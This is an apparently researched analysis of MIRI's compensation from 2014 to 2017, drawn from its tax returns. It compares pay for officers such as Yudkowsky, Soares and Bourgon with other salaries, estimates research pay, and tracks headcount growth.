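MIRI paid four officers between 2014 and 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and senior researcher, was the highest paid every year. The table uses ProPublica's figures for pay before benefits. A dash means MIRI did not list the person as an officer that year.

| Officer | Main role | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior researcher | $103,120 | $112,040 | $122,490 | $125,000 |
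| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director until 2015 | $67,000 | $27,083 | – | – |
| Nate Soares | Executive director from 2015 | – | $66,250 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | – | – | $76,394 | $79,411 |

For 2013, ProPublica lists only the officers' total pay, $221,132 including benefits. The full return would have the names and individual amounts. The total was $36,327 higher than in 2014, so MIRI either had another paid officer in 2013 or paid the same people more.

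The executive director always earned much less than Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser's pay was 65 percent of Yudkowsky's in 2014, and Soares's was 56 percent in 2017. Soares was the lowest-paid officer in 2016 and 2017, when he also earned less than Bourgon.

Working hours could explain the gap between Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's pay in 2014, but not the gap between Yudkowsky's and Soares's in 2015. In Siviq's copy of the 2014 return, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky worked an average of 60 hours a week and Muehlhauser 40. Over a full year, Yudkowsky earned about $33 an hour and Muehlhauser about $32. Soares also worked 60 hours a week, according to Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares*, a page on the Siviq site. In 2015 he earned about $21 an hour, compared with Yudkowsky's $36. These rates are approximate because the hours are MIRI's round estimates.

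The returns don't give annual pay rates, but the 2015 amounts allow a guess at them for the two executive directors. Muehlhauser's $27,083 equals five months' pay at $65,000 a year. Soares's $66,250 would fit five months at $61,000 a year and seven at $70,000. If so, his salary rose by $9,000 when he became executive director.

On Form 990, an organization also lists up to five other employees who earned more than $100,000. MIRI listed none from 2014 to 2017, so Yudkowsky was its only researcher who earned more than that.

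### How the board set pay

MIRI's *Compensation Policy* sets three conditions for officers' pay. The board or a compensation committee must approve it, without anyone who has a conflict of interest taking part. They must use data on what similar organizations pay similarly qualified people in comparable jobs, and they must record their discussions and decisions at the time. MIRI's returns for 2014 to 2016 repeat this almost word for word, but mention only the board.

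The conditions closely follow a US tax rule on excessive pay. If a charity meets them, its pay is presumed reasonable unless the IRS can show otherwise. Charities therefore have a good reason to adopt this wording whatever they pay. MIRI didn't name the organizations it used for comparison or give their pay levels, so readers of the returns cannot check how the board arrived at its figures.

Yudkowsky sat on the board and would have had to stay out of decisions about his own pay. In 2014 the other four voting members were all independent, which broadly means they had no paid job or significant business with MIRI. In Siviq's copy of the 2015 return, only three of the five voting members were independent, apparently because Soares had joined the board. None of the independent members was paid.

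Siviq also compares each charity's highest officer pay, including benefits, with that of other charities of similar size. MIRI ranked above 75 percent of them in 2014 and 78 percent in 2015. The comparison doesn't adjust for type of work or local living costs, which are high in Berkeley. The highest-paid officer at most charities is presumably the chief executive, but MIRI would have ranked lower on its executive director's pay.

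### What the officer line includes

Officer compensation is the expense line for the pay and benefits of current officers, directors and key employees, whatever work they do. MIRI's policy defines a key employee as someone who earns more than $150,000 and meets other tests. Nobody at MIRI earned that much from 2014 to 2017, so in those years the line covers only the officers in the table.

In 2014, the amount on the line for officers' pay, $184,805, equals the pay and benefits listed for Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The 2015 total of $197,733 covers only Yudkowsky and Soares. It leaves out Muehlhauser's $31,158 in pay and benefits because MIRI's preparer classed him as a former officer. Including it would bring the total to $228,891. Under IRS instructions, a person who was an officer at any time in the year normally counts as a current one, so his pay arguably belonged on this line. The preparer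 probably put it under other salaries, the line for everyone else's wages.

The line then rose by $105,648 in 2016, to $303,381. Bourgon's pay and benefits of $89,383 account for 85 percent of the increase. He had already worked at MIRI since 2012, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, and his earlier pay would have been in other salaries. The rest of the increase came from Yudkowsky and Soares, who together cost $16,265 more than in 2015. Without Bourgon, and with Muehlhauser added back for 2015, the cost of officers fell slightly, from $228,891 to $213,998.

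Bourgon's move also makes the growth in other salaries look smaller than it was. That line rose 49 percent in 2016. If Bourgon earned about as much in 2015 as in 2016, and Muehlhauser's pay was also in other salaries, everyone else on that line together earned about $327,000 in 2015, and their pay nearly doubled to $641,934 in 2016.

### Officers and other staff

Almost all the growth in MIRI's payroll came from people who were not officers.

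| Year | Officer compensation | Other salaries | Officers' share of the two | Both as share of expenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | $221,132 | $80,257 | 73% | 43% |
| 2014 | $184,805 | $253,532 | 42% | 46% |
| 2015 | $197,733 | $430,777 | 31% | 38% |
| 2016 | $303,381 | $641,934 | 32% | 54% |
| 2017 | $301,064 | $864,521 | 26% | 55% |

In 2013 MIRI spent nearly three times as much on its officers as on the wages of all its other employees. By 2017 officer compensation had grown by 36 percent and other wages had grown almost elevenfold, which reversed the ratio.

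The comparison slightly overstates the officers' share because their line includes benefits, while benefits for the rest of the staff are listed separately ($23,529 in 2014 and $49,640 in 2015). Pay rose by 43 percent in 2015, but it was a low share of expenses because MIRI spent heavily on workshops and legal fees that year.

### An estimate of research pay

Neither the officer pay line nor the other salaries line shows what MIRI paid for research. Yudkowsky is a researcher, but his pay is in the officer line because he was also a director and the board's secretary. The other salaries line covers pay for administrators and fundraisers as well as researchers.

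A rough estimate is possible from the part of each line that MIRI assigned to program work.

| Year | Program part of officer compensation | Program part of other salaries | Estimated research pay | Share of all expenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | $122,001 | $136,386 | $258,387 | 27% |
| 2015 | $143,816 | $260,164 | $403,980 | 24% |
| 2016 | $217,969 | Probably $518,227 | About $736,000 | 42% |

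The 2016 estimate is less certain because the searchable text of MIRI's posted return is garbled, and $518,227 is only the most likely reading. The shares of pay allocated to programs in 2017 are not known. If they were the same as in 2016, research pay would have been about $914,000.

The method counts some pay that was not for research, because program work also includes outreach and organizing workshops. In 2016 the program part of officer compensation was $81,378 more than Yudkowsky's entire pay and benefits. MIRI must therefore have assigned at least that much of Soares's and Bourgon's compensation to programs, which is nearly half of their combined total. Soares may have spent some of his time on research, but Bourgon's job was running operations. Even Yudkowsky's pay was not all for research, since he spent part of 2014 writing fiction.

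The estimate also leaves out researchers whom MIRI paid as contractors. The program part of contract services was $48,902 in 2014, $168,858 in 2015 and $232,426 in 2016. If all of it had gone to research, the 2015 estimate would be about $573,000, but some of this money paid for help with workshops and other projects. Payroll taxes on program staff would add $22,027 in 2014 and $34,312 in 2015.

The 2016 estimate is hard to compare with the earlier ones because MIRI apparently assigned 81 percent of other salaries to programs that year, up from 54 percent in 2014 and 60 percent in 2015. Part of the jump probably came from Bourgon's move to the officer line, if MIRI had previously charged much of his pay to management. MIRI's new tax preparer may also have divided salaries differently. The estimate rose by 82 percent in 2016, but actual research pay probably rose by less.

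### Headcount and research hires

The employee count in the returns includes everyone who received a wage statement during the year, even people who stayed only a few months. Dividing other salaries by the number of employees who were not current officers gives a rough average.

| Year | Employees | Research hires | Other salaries per employee |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2014 | 8 | Two research fellows | About $42,000 |
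| 2015 | 13 | Four research fellows and three interns | About $39,000 |
| 2016 | Apparently 16 | Fewer than in 2015 | About $49,000 |
| 2017 | Not known | At least three | Not known |

The averages are lower than typical full-time salaries because some employees worked only part of the year. In 2015 the count included Muehlhauser, who left during the year, and possibly the interns.

The number of employees grew by 63 percent in 2015, while officer compensation and other salaries together grew by 43 percent. In 2016 headcount grew by only about 23 percent and pay by 50 percent. Pay probably lagged headcount because many of the people MIRI hired in 2015 started partway through the year, and 2016 was their first full year on the payroll. MIRI wrote in its 2016 return that it had doubled its research team in 2015. It then slowed its hiring to integrate the new researchers and write up a backlog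 of results.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) names Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen among that year's new research staff. More researchers left in 2017 than MIRI had expected, but the returns don't record departures, so the net change in the research team is unclear. Other salaries still rose by $222,587, or 35 percent. That would pay for four or five more people at the 2016 average. Raises, or a full year's pay for people who joined during 2016, could also explain part of the increase.

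Most of the large gifts of 2017 came too late to affect that year's pay much, but MIRI was already preparing to grow faster. It had previously hired only researchers whose judgement about promising research directions closely matched its own. It relaxed this requirement because it thought it understood its research problems well enough to make use of more mathematicians and engineers.

The effect on the payroll showed in 2018, when other salaries rose by 86 percent to $1.6 million. Edward Kmett, an employee, replaced an officer as the highest-paid person, earning $221,795. Soares's pay rose to $93,333 in 2018 and $128,290 in 2019, while Yudkowsky's stayed at $125,000 in 2018.

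By 2024 Yudkowsky earned $599,970, and officer compensation had reached $3.1 million. The five paid officers that year received only about $1.45 million in pay and benefits, so the total must also have included other senior employees. Comparing MIRI's officer compensation over the long term therefore requires the individual names as well as the totals.
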